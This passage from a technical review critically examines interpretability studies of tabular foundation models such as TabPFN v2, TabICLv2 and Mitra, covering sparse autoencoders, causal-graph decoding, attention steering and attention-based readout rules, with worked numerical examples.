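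*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), an interactive tool for browsing the scores by layer, neuron or code, corrects several of these problems. It replaces surprisal with saliency, which is the mutual information itself, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a weak association gets a low score even if it ranks first. Selectivity becomes the share of a neuron's total saliency that belongs to one code.

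The tool also tests significance by shuffling patients' codes and recomputing every score. Each shuffle moves a patient's full set of codes to another patient, which keeps the relations between codes intact. A real score counts as significant only if it exceeds the highest score in nearly every shuffle.

Knauer and colleagues applied the tool to the same four tasks with a newer version of TabPFN that has 24 layers and therefore 4,608 neurons. They dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases and removed training patients who also appeared in the test set. Fewer than 1% of neurons (at most 46) were significant. The best pairs involved mental disorders, depression, cancer, obesity, heart failure, fluid and electrolyte disorders, and circulatory disease. Neither congenital malformations nor transport accidents appeared among them, although 24 one-letter codes again remained after the filter. This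 makes it more likely that the original top pairs were artifacts of the method, but the change of model could also explain the difference.

Shuffling rules out pure chance, but a neuron could still be copying an input column. Neuron 162 in layer 0 responded to E87, a code for fluid and electrolyte disorders, and much less to E86, the code for volume depletion. One input column covers both conditions. Knauer and colleagues read the result as consistent with the network separating them, but the column alone could produce the same difference. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have E87, another 40 have E86, and the column marks all 240. The column's mutual information with each code, divided by the average entropy of the two variables, is then 0.75 for E87 and 0.17 for E86.

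The other example is neuron 145 in layer 22, which responded to circulatory disease. Among patients with that code, heart arrhythmia and high blood pressure were two of the four columns most closely associated with the neuron. The study did not use an untrained baseline to check whether random mixtures of the input columns would score as well, and it did not test whether changing either neuron alters a prediction.

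### Superposition

Even if a network represents diagnoses, single neurons may be the wrong place to look for them. A vector of 192 numbers has room for at most 192 perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than this by letting their directions overlap:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the hidden state, each f is the direction of one concept, and each a is how strongly that concept is present. The number of concepts, m, is larger than the number of neurons, but most of the a's are zero for any one input.

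Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if the concepts' directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When the first two concepts are present together, each reads as only 0.5, so the scheme works best for concepts that rarely coincide. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it would look unselective in a search over single neurons, even though each concept has its own direction.

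Sparse autoencoders are small networks that try to recover such directions. They compute

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z has more entries than x, often many times more. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the hidden state, and the second rewards using few entries of z. Each column of W₂ is a candidate direction for one concept. To interpret an entry, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most and identify what they have in common.

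The method may be better suited to finding unexpected concepts than to checking for diagnoses chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers did no better with an autoencoder's output than with the language model's hidden states. They argue that autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For a known code such as heart failure, an ordinary probe is more suitable.

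### Interpretable features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretable entries are evidence of something the network learned (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. Another language model described 100 entries from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to recognise text that activated them. In many settings, recognition scores were similar for trained and random networks, but they fell to about chance when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

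One possible reason is that language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, and random layers largely preserve this sparsity. However, features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, whereas those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues also cite contrary results from chess-playing transformers, where autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They accept that autoencoders may find real structure, but argue that high average scores are insufficient evidence of it.

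Later work raised a related doubt about the autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of entries active for each input, recovered 43%.

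Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of them near random starting values. When directions could move only a limited distance, interpretability was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal training, and a score for targeted edits was 0.73, compared with 0.72. The limit still left room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, the main model tested, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When they froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. The usual measures therefore reflect some learning, though less than their high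 values suggest. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

It is also unclear whether one correct set of features exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and described this as some evidence that no single decomposition is right. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can work well without learning features that another training run would reproduce.

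### Sparse autoencoders for tables

No one appears to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on a pre-trained tabular foundation model, but the method has been used on other scientific models. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applied it to a neutrino model, and *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied it to two models of gene activity in single cells. For one of these, scGPT, the study trained an autoencoder with 2,048 entries for each layer on about 3.6 million hidden states.

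Columns, unlike genes, change meaning from one dataset to the next. A sparse autoencoder trained on many tables might therefore find general features, such as one that marks rows far from the context, but would be unlikely to find one for heart failure. An autoencoder trained on a single fit could find features for diagnoses, but they might not carry over to another hospital's table. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for diagnoses, since most patients lack any given one. It is a poor assumption for some quantities that other studies have looked for, such as a slope or a product of two columns, which are usually nonzero in every row.

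*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trains a new network for each dataset, so the columns stay fixed. It first trains an ordinary neural network on the table, then trains a sparse autoencoder on that network's last hidden layer, and finally retrains the output layer to predict from the autoencoder's reconstruction. The steps from the autoencoder's entries to the class scores are linear, so each score is a weighted sum of those entries. A separate program looks for a simple rule that describes the rows that activate each entry most.

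On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, XNNTab had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.795. The ordinary network scored 0.796 and gradient-boosted trees scored 0.815. The gap between XNNTab and the trees was larger on Covertype, where they scored 0.878 and 0.942, respectively.

The rules only partly describe the model's entries, although Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable. On the Adult dataset, the best rule for one entry, "not married, below a certain level of education, and with limited capital gains", covers 76% of the rows that strongly activate it. The rule for another, "women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week", covers 24%. The program finds no rule for some entries, but the prediction still uses them. An average prediction involves 3.3 active entries on a spam dataset and 115 on Covertype. The same three researchers acknowledged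 in an earlier version, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), that several rules were redundant.

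## Do TabPFN's embeddings and attention reveal causes and relevant columns?

Most of TabPFN's training tables come from structural causal models, so the network might have learned to work out which columns cause which. Two studies report evidence of this in TabPFN v2. One decodes a whole causal graph from the network's embeddings (its hidden states), and the other finds that attention in the later layers picks out the direct causes of the label. Both results are hard to interpret, because a table often doesn't contain enough information to identify causes, and a network can predict well without identifying them.

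### What a table can show about causes

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Take three variables with mean 0 and variance 1, where

Y = 0.6X + noise, Z = 0.8Y + noise

and the noise is Gaussian. The graph is X → Y → Z. The correlation is 0.6 between X and Y, 0.8 between Y and Z, and 0.48 between X and Z. The reversed chain X ← Y ← Z can produce exactly the same correlations, and so can the fork X ← Y → Z. Since means, variances and correlations fully determine a Gaussian distribution, no number of rows can separate these three graphs, which form an equivalence class. Nonlinear mechanisms or non-Gaussian noise can sometimes break the tie. Interventions can too: if someone sets Z by hand and Y doesn't change, Z is not a cause of Y.

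Now let Y be the label. The best prediction from the other two columns is about 0.28X + 0.67Z, whichever of the three graphs is true. In the first graph, Z is an effect of the label, yet it gets more than twice the weight of X, the cause. Training on prediction errors therefore does not generally reward a network for relying on causes rather than effects. The network needs the columns in the label's Markov blanket, which are the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

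### Decoding a graph from the hidden states

Swelam and colleagues (2025), in *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, froze TabPFN v2 and trained a second network to turn its hidden states into a causal graph. This graph decoder starts with 30 learnable vectors per column. Over several layers, they collect information from the hidden states through attention across rows and across columns. The graph decoder then summarises each column's vectors and derives a parent vector u and a child vector v from the summary. The probability of an arrow from column i to column j is

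P(i → j) = sigmoid(uᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training compared these probabilities with the true graphs of synthetic tables, over 100,000 steps of 32 tables each.

The tables had up to 20 columns, linear or smooth nonlinear mechanisms, and several kinds of noise. Each of the 500 test tables had 300 ordinary rows and 300 rows in which the generator had set one column to an arbitrary value. An extra input next to each cell marked whether the generator had set it.

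On ROC-AUC, which measures how well true arrows rank above absent ones, the method came close to AVICI, a network trained specifically for causal discovery. It beat three statistical algorithms (GIES, IGSP and DCDI), though DCDI ran on only 50 tables. Average precision, which depends more on whether the top-ranked arrows are correct, fell as tables got wider. Some of this fall is automatic. With one arrow per column, arrows make up 5 of the 20 ordered pairs in a five-column table but only 20 of the 380 in a twenty-column table, so the score of a random ranking drops from about 0.25 to 0.05. But AVICI's scores fell less, so this effect can't explain the whole fall. The paper plots all these results as curves and doesn't give exact scores.

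This study includes an untrained baseline, which most studies in this field lack. Average precision was lower when the graph decoder learned from a TabPFN with random weights, or from the vectors that enter TabPFN's first layer. So TabPFN's training contributed something useful, but it may not have been the graph. The graph decoder accounts for most of the 3.6 million trainable parameters and uses the same two kinds of attention as AVICI, which learns causal discovery from raw tables. The decoder could therefore do much of the causal discovery itself, using intermediate statistics from TabPFN's layers, such as which columns vary together. Consistent with this, performance was lowest without a separate graph decoder, when the learnable vectors went through TabPFN as if they were query rows.

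The marked interventions also make the task easier. If Y shifts in the rows where the generator set X, X is a direct or indirect cause of Y. The graph decoder can learn this rule even if TabPFN has not inferred the direction of any arrow. The study reports no test on purely observational tables, although they made up a quarter of the training tables. Linear Gaussian tables would be especially useful for such a test, because a method could choose correctly between equivalent graphs only by exploiting regularities in the generator.

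Hidden states from layers 4 to 6 gave better results than those from the first or last layers. However, according to the appendix, the graph decoder has as many layers as the part of TabPFN it reads, so differences in decoder depth may also have affected the results. Using the same simple decoder at every layer would avoid this problem.

### Attention to direct causes

In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) examined attention weights directly. They generated 300 linear and 300 nonlinear tables from known graphs with 5 to 12 variables, and gave TabPFN v2 a context of 150 rows from each table. They measured how much feature attention each column receives from the label position, which in a query row is the answer token.

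Their score is the AUROC (also called ROC-AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen direct cause receives more attention than a randomly chosen column that is not a direct cause. Suppose two direct causes receive weights of 0.30 and 0.15, and three other columns receive 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The direct cause has the larger weight in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random weights would give about 0.5. The table shows the averages for the linear tables, with layers numbered from zero.

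| Layer | Regression model | Classification model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| 8 | 0.962 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.941 |

The score of 0.185 at layer 1 of the regression model is far below chance. Attention there is so consistently higher on the wrong columns that reversing the ranking would give 0.815. Li and colleagues call this a transient anti-causal representation but don't test that interpretation. A layer that attended mainly to the columns least related to the label could produce the same score.

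They call the jump at layer 4 a causal phase transition. But the label was always the last variable in its graph, so none of the columns were its effects. Its Markov blanket, the smallest set of columns needed to predict it, therefore consists of exactly its direct causes. In the linear tables, a regression of the label on all the columns has nonzero slopes only for direct causes, apart from sampling error. Ranking columns by the size of their slopes should therefore also give a high AUROC, even though ordinary regression does not distinguish causes from effects.

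The difference between direct and indirect causes also fits this explanation, because an indirect cause adds nothing to the prediction once the direct causes are known. At layer 11, direct causes received an average weight of 0.276, while indirect causes and unrelated columns both received about 0.076. The scores are good evidence that attention in the later layers tracks relevance, but they can't distinguish relevance from causation.

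Placing the label in the middle of the causal graph would separate attention to relevant columns from attention to causes. If the label is Y in the chain X → Y → Z, attention should be higher on Z if it tracks relevance and higher on X if it tracks causes. The tables would need nonlinear mechanisms or marked interventions so that the direction of the arrows can in principle be recovered.

Li and colleagues also claim that attention reflects the strength of a direct cause but not its sign. At the last layer, causes with positive and negative effects received similar weights, 0.282 and 0.272. Yet they report a correlation of 0.231 between attention and the signed strength of the effect. This correlation should be close to zero if attention responded equally to both signs. They may have calculated it from absolute values.

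The two studies measured different things, although the jump at layer 4 seems to match the middle layers that worked best for the graph decoder. The graph decoder predicts arrows between all columns, and attention between columns shows no such jump. Individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, were near chance at identifying these arrows. A logistic regression on the weights of all six heads reached an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.68, and did no better at the last layer than at the first.

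### Steering attention towards known causes

Li and colleagues then used a causal graph to change the model's attention. Attention weights come from raw scores S through the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum. Steering adds a constant to the scores of chosen columns:

weights = softmax(S + γM)

where M is 1 for a chosen column and 0 for the others. With γ = 2, a chosen column's weight grows by a factor of e², or 7.4, before the division. If five columns have weights of 0.20 each and the researcher boosts one of them, its weight rises to 0.65.

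The graph comes from outside TabPFN, either from the program that generated the table or from a separate causal-discovery algorithm. The hope is that the label's causes will still predict it when conditions change, while other correlations break down. To test this, Li and colleagues generated 144 synthetic tables and, in the test rows, altered a column that was not a cause of the label. Steering towards the causes raised AUROC by an average of 0.029 when they tuned γ on the same kind of change, and by 0.011 when they tuned it on a different kind. In the second case, steering helped on 44% of the tables, and tuning resulted in no steering in 40% of cases. Steering with a random graph did not produce the gain.

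Li and colleagues also used measurements of 11 signalling proteins, for which biologists have an accepted causal graph. TabPFN predicted one protein, P38, with an AUROC of 0.689 under normal conditions and 0.459 after a drug changed the system. Steering towards P38's only measured cause raised the AUROC after the drug to 0.551, while steering with a random graph improved it by only 0.013. These are best-case figures because they picked γ using the test data.

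Steering did little to improve predictions for real patients. Across five outcomes in people with spinal cord injuries, the only significant gain was for length of stay after surgery, where R² rose from 0.656 to 0.685. Choosing γ from the training data alone reduced this gain from 0.029 to 0.009, within the margin of error. The gain came from boosting the estimated Markov blanket. Boosting only the estimated causes lowered R² by 0.017, so the result doesn't show that boosting causes works better than boosting other useful predictors.

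At γ = 2, the average gain on synthetic data fell from 0.021 in TabPFN version 2 to 0.003 in version 2.5, and trying other layers did not restore it. Even where steering works, it shows only that predictions depend on this part of attention, not that TabPFN had represented the graph, because the researcher supplied the graph.

### Irrelevant and redundant columns

Hu and Ghelichi (2026) used a simpler test of relevance in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*. They gave TabPFN classification tables with two informative columns and a growing number of random ones. In the smallest experiment they describe in detail, with six random columns, attention went mainly to the label at layer 3 (counting from one) but had concentrated on the two informative columns by layer 12. Those two columns still received the most attention when the table had 512 columns, and accuracy stayed high.

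When Hu and Ghelichi replaced some of the random columns with nonlinear transformations of the informative ones, accuracy stayed high, but the transformed columns drew attention away from the originals and sometimes pushed one of them out of the top two. The generator had used only the two original columns to produce the label, so some of the attention was going to substitutes that carried the same information. Hu and Ghelichi acknowledge that this makes it difficult to identify the true causal variables.

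The ideal predictor for sparse linear tables shows why attention can focus on a relevant column without any causal information. In the formula given earlier, this predictor multiplies each least-squares slope cⱼ by the probability qⱼ that column j matters. If the columns are uncorrelated and exactly one of them matters, this probability is

qⱼ = exp(a cⱼ²) / Σᵢ exp(a cᵢ²), with a = nλ / (2σ²)

where n is the number of context rows, σ² is the noise variance and λ is the shrinkage factor from before. This is a softmax, the same function that produces attention weights. With 50 rows, a signal strength of 1 and σ = 1.5, a is about 10.6. Three columns with slopes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then have probabilities of about 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. Zhao and colleagues show that a network with feature attention could make predictions this way, though they don't claim that trained networks do. The calculation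 uses only each column's association with the label.

Keeping columns separate may make this calculation easier to learn. In the comparison of two small designs described earlier, Zhao and colleagues tested tables with only one relevant column. Using one vector per row raised the error by 0.34 of the ideal predictions' mean square for ten-column tables and by 0.63 for twenty-column tables. They also prove that a predictor can't match the ideal one on sparse tables if it can only compute weighted sums of the context labels, with weights that depend only on the columns. Such a predictor can weight rows by similarity, but it can't use the labels to decide which columns should count towards similarity. Deep networks with one vector per row don't have this restriction, so the proof suggests, but doesn't establish, that they would have the same difficulty.

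Released models also differ in how well they ignore noise. Zhao and colleagues added seven noise columns for every original column to 42 real regression datasets. Median R² fell by 0.071 in TabDPT, a tabular foundation model that uses one vector per row, but by only 0.0014 in TabPFN v2. It fell by 0.0026 in TabICLv2 and 0.0017 in TabPFN-3, although both compress each row before the later layers. A network can therefore ignore noise columns without keeping a separate vector for each column throughout. Differences in training data may also contribute to TabDPT's larger drop.

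Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the models used the noise columns. They shuffled the values of one noise column among the query rows and measured how much the predictions changed. On the same datasets, TabDPT's predictions changed more than 8.5 times as much as TabPFN v2's. This is more direct evidence than attention weights because it measures a column's effect on the predictions.

### Is attention an explanation?

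Natural language processing researchers have argued for years over whether attention weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text models with a single attention step over words. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

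Neither condition held consistently. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the prediction is to each word. In one negative review, the model originally gave heavy weight to the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found different attention weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one. In one test, they trained models to use different attention weights and also found alternative weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which reviews the debate, takes this as a sign that attention is not always a faithful explanation. It also describes a way to train models to put little attention on certain words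 while still relying on them.

Jain and Wallace's main models mixed information between neighbouring words before the attention step. In simpler models without this mixing, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. TabPFN v2 also mixes information between columns in every layer, so by layer 10 the vector at the position for floor area may also contain information about age and distance to the station. A large attention weight on that vector therefore doesn't mean that the network is using floor area alone.

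The size of the vectors also matters. An attention weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. Later layers can also cancel a contribution, and information can bypass the attention step because each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't treat concentrated attention as evidence of a mechanism. In their experiment on TabPFN v2, described earlier, they weakened the messages themselves. For relevant columns, weakening last-layer messages in query rows changed the corresponding slopes 8.9 times as much as weakening them in context rows. This supports the view that late feature attention in query rows helps control the predictions, although the intervention affected messages to every position in the row, not just the answer token.

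In the patient data, the model was also about equally accurate with different attention patterns. When Li and colleagues predicted osteomyelitis, a bone infection, steering the model's attention made it rely more on columns recorded earlier in the patient's care. The ratio of those columns' importance to that of the others rose from 2.73 to 4.24, as measured by Shapley values, which estimate how much each column contributes to a prediction. Accuracy barely changed, so it gave no basis for preferring one pattern of reliance over the other.

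## Attention-weighted votes and class averages as accounts of the prediction

Sample attention might explain a prediction more directly than feature attention does. If a prediction were an average of the context labels, weighted by sample attention, a reader could see from the weights which rows determined it. Biloš and colleagues tested this idea and a rival one based on class averages. For each of TabPFN v2, Mitra and TabICLv2, they looked for a readout rule, a simple formula that turns the model's attention weights or hidden states into its prediction. They used 49 classification datasets and 10 regression datasets.

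### Two rules on one small table

For TabPFN v2 and Mitra, the best rule is a weighted vote based on sample attention in layer 9. Let αᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ be the weight that attention head h gives to context row i when it updates the query row. With H heads, the vote for class c is

p̂(c) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ · 1[yᵢ = c]

where 1[yᵢ = c] equals 1 if row i has label c and 0 otherwise. The score of a class is the total attention that its rows receive.

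The rule for TabICLv2 uses the hidden states after the last layer. Let h be the query row's hidden state and μ_c the average hidden state of the context rows with label c. The rule picks the class whose average is nearest, with probabilities

p̂(c) = exp(−‖h − μ_c‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖h − μₖ‖²)

The table below lists five context flats, each with a high or low rent. The attention weights and hidden states are invented, and each hidden state has two numbers instead of TabICLv2's 512. The query flat's hidden state is (2, 1).

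| Context flat | Rent | Attention from the query | Final hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | 0.70 | (2, 2) |
| B | high | 0.02 | (8, 2) |
| C | low | 0.16 | (0, 1) |
| D | low | 0.06 | (0, 3) |
| E | low | 0.06 | (0, −1) |

The attention-weighted vote is 0.72 for high and 0.28 for low, so it picks high. The class averages are (5, 2) for high and (0, 1) for low. Their squared distances from the query are 10 and 4, so the class-average rule picks low with a probability of 0.998. The rules disagree because flat B pulls the average for high rents away from flat A, which is the closest flat to the query.

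They also respond differently to changes in the context. If flat A's label changes to low, the vote switches to low, while the class-average rule still picks low. If flat B leaves the table, the vote barely moves, but the average for high rents shifts to (2, 2) and the class-average rule switches to high. (In a real network, either change would also alter the attention weights and hidden states.)

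### How closely the rules match the models

Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful if it meets four criteria:

- Its class probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- Cohen's kappa between its labels and the model's is at least 0.8.
- It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule uses.

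Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the rule and the model each choose the more common of two classes 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of rows by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.69. The paper marks this criterion as met for most classifiers but doesn't give the values.

| Model | Rule | Mean correlation | Model's accuracy | Rule's accuracy | Datasets that pass |
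|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | vote | 0.89 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 40 of 49 |
| TabICLv2 | class average | not reported | 0.864 | 0.854 | 43 of 49 |
| Mitra | vote | 0.89 | 0.860 | 0.815 | not reported |

The vote's mean accuracy is 5.0 points below TabPFN v2's, even though it passes a 3-point criterion on 40 of the 49 datasets. The appendix shows that the pass counts apply the thresholds to each dataset separately, and only for correlation and accuracy. The vote loses at most 1 point on 36 datasets and at most 3 on another four, for a total of at most 48 points. A mean gap of 5.0 across 49 datasets implies a total loss of 245 points, so the vote must lose an average of at least about 22 points on the other nine. At least six of those nine have six or more classes.

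The appendix also defines the accuracy criterion as an average over all 49 datasets, and TabPFN v2's vote fails by that definition. Without the ten-class datasets, the gap is about 2 points and the vote passes. But Biloš and colleagues judge Mitra's vote by its mean gap of 4.5 points and conclude that it fails. Mitra's vote is slightly closer to its model than TabPFN v2's is, so the verdicts differ because of how the gaps were calculated.

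The vote's mean correlation with TabPFN v2 falls from 0.93 on two-class datasets to 0.80 on ten-class ones. Biloš and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward networks in the last three layers supply the part of the prediction that the vote misses. Even on one two-class dataset, about faults in steel plates, the vote gave the same label as TabPFN v2 on only about 74% of rows.

Across the benchmark, the attention-weighted vote and TabPFN v2 agree on 87.4% of rows. Much of this agreement is easy to achieve, since a vote among the five context rows nearest in the raw columns agrees with TabPFN v2 on 81.3%. TabICLv2, which is supposed to use a different method, matches TabPFN v2's predictions better than the attention-weighted vote does, agreeing on 93.4% of rows.

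The published agreement rates also show that the vote captures little of what is specific to TabPFN v2. The vote agrees with TabICLv2 on 86.2% of rows, only 1.2 points less than with TabPFN v2 itself. On rows where the two networks give the same label, the vote matches both or neither, so this difference comes entirely from the 6.6% of rows where they disagree. The vote therefore matches TabPFN v2 on at most 59% of those rows.

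The class-average rule reproduces TabICLv2's labels well, but so do other simple classifiers. Predictions from the five nearest context rows in the final hidden states match TabICLv2's labels on 93.6% of rows, compared with 92.2% for class averages, and a linear classifier is almost as accurate as the model. These results show that TabICLv2 separates the classes well in its final hidden states, but not that it compares a query with class averages.

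Neither rule reproduces its model's confidence. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rises from 0.043 in TabPFN v2 to 0.201 for the vote, and from 0.042 in TabICLv2 to 0.463 for class averages. A classifier that is right 85% of the time can only have an error of 0.463 if its confidence is far too low. Rescaling the distances might correct much of this without changing any predicted labels.

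For regression, the vote becomes a weighted average of the context labels. Its mean correlation with TabPFN v2's predictions is 0.745 across ten datasets, or 0.89 without a forest-fire dataset whose labels the model cannot predict.

No simple rule accounts for the predictions of TabICLv2's regression model. At the best layer, the attention-weighted average has a correlation of 0.73 with the model's predictions, but its R² against the true labels is only 0.064, compared with the model's 0.805. Attention is spread so evenly that the average hardly changes from one query to the next, and correlation does not depend on how much it varies. Averaging the five nearest context rows in the final hidden states gives a higher R² of 0.577, which is still well below the model's.

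### Removing the attention and exchanging the rules

Biloš and colleagues tested whether TabPFN v2 needs its layer-9 attention by making the weights equal. On ten classification datasets, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The vote rule predicts this result, because with equal weights each class's score is its share of the context. In regression, R² fell from 0.789 to 0.585. The loss was smaller partly because attention in the regression model is already much more even.

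In TabICLv2, by contrast, equal weights in the first layer, the last layer or any pair of neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by less than 4 points on average. Only equal weights in all 12 layers caused a large drop, of 29 points. TabPFN v2 therefore depends on one layer of sample attention in a way that TabICLv2 does not. This is better evidence than the comparison of their outputs that the two models work differently.

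However, this experiment removes the attention, so it does not test the fourth faithfulness criterion, which requires an intervention that keeps the attention and removes the components outside the rule. In a control on the same datasets, zeroing the feed-forward network in any one layer lowered accuracy to 0.415, although the vote doesn't include those networks. Biloš and colleagues conclude that layer-9 attention is necessary but not sufficient. The size of the drop in accuracy in the control needs checking, because Balef and colleagues found that skipping a whole middle or late layer often made little difference.

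Exchanging the rules between models tests whether each rule is specific to its own model.

| Model | Own accuracy | Vote | Five nearest rows | Class averages | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

Class averages lower accuracy by 33 points in TabPFN v2, and the attention-weighted vote lowers it by 40 points in TabICLv2. Biloš and colleagues take this as evidence that each network produces hidden states suited to its own rule.

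The evidence on the attention-weighted vote in TabICLv2 is good. The experiment used the layer with the sharpest attention for each dataset, but even the most favourable layer raised accuracy to only 0.601. A vote can't work well when the weights are nearly equal.

The mismatch between context and query rows, which may also have distorted the layerwise probes, could more simply explain why class averages fail in TabPFN v2. Averages taken from context rows, whose label vectors contain their known labels, could predict the classes of query rows poorly even if the query rows formed clear groups.

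Two other results fit this explanation. Biloš and colleagues chose the layer where class averages worked best on held-out rows. This was typically layer 0, yet accuracy on query rows fell to 0.305. That could happen if the held-out rows came from the context, since their labels are easiest to read at the start. The analysis left out the label vector for Mitra, which lost only 9 points with class averages even though it supposedly uses a vote like TabPFN v2. A fairer test would calculate the averages from extra query rows whose labels the researcher knows but the model doesn't.

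### Attacks based on the rules

If the rules describe how the models predict, we should be able to use them to predict which changes to the data will reduce accuracy most. Biloš and colleagues tested eight changes on 24 datasets. They compared the three models with XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, and with an ordinary neural network, both trained from scratch on the altered context. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for four of the changes.

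| Change | TabPFN v2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of central rows | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Replace values with their ranks | 8.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Take the cube root of values | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Shrink the main directions of variation, enlarge the rest | 8.3 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of central rows, the 15% of context rows that lie closest to many others, and expected this to corrupt the vote. The results barely distinguish voting from class averaging. Of the three models, TabPFN v2 loses the most and Mitra the least, even though both supposedly vote, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Wrong labels on central rows would also harm almost any classifier. Mitra loses no more than the ordinary neural network, and XGBoost loses more than any of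 the three models.

Replacing values with their ranks keeps their order within each column but removes the distances between them. TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 lose about twice as much as the neural network, which the paper treats as evidence that their readout rules are responsible. But TabPFN v2 loses only 0.4 points more than XGBoost. Mitra loses almost nothing, which Biloš and colleagues attribute to its pre-processing, which already converts values to quantiles. How much a model loses may therefore depend more on its pre-processing than on its readout.

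XGBoost's drop of 7.6 points also suggests that the ranking did more than remove distances. Trees split columns at thresholds, so changes that preserve order should hardly affect them, and the cube root did not hurt XGBoost's performance. The drop would make more sense if the procedure ranked context and query rows separately, so that the same rank stood for different values. Breaking ties by row number may also have added noise.

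The example with five flats suggests more specific attacks. Flipping the label of the row that receives the most attention from a query should change a vote but often not which class average is nearest. Removing a distant row that receives little attention should do the reverse. Running each attack on all three models would test the rules more directly than changes that harm most classifiers.

### The vote as kernel smoothing

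The vote is a form of Nadaraya–Watson regression, a classical method that *Towards a Relationship-Aware Transformer for Tabular Data* (2025) describes as a sum of training targets weighted by similarity. With a kernel K that measures the similarity of two rows, the prediction is

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Attention has the same form, with exp(sᵢ) in place of the kernel, where sᵢ is the raw attention score for context row i.

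The kernel's width determines how local the average is. In the original rent table, the flats of 40, 65, 80 and 55 m² rent for 900, 1,250, 1,300 and 850. For a flat of 70 m², a Gaussian kernel with a width of 10 m² predicts 1,193. A width of 30 m² gives the more distant flats more influence and lowers the prediction to 1,099, close to the overall mean of 1,075.

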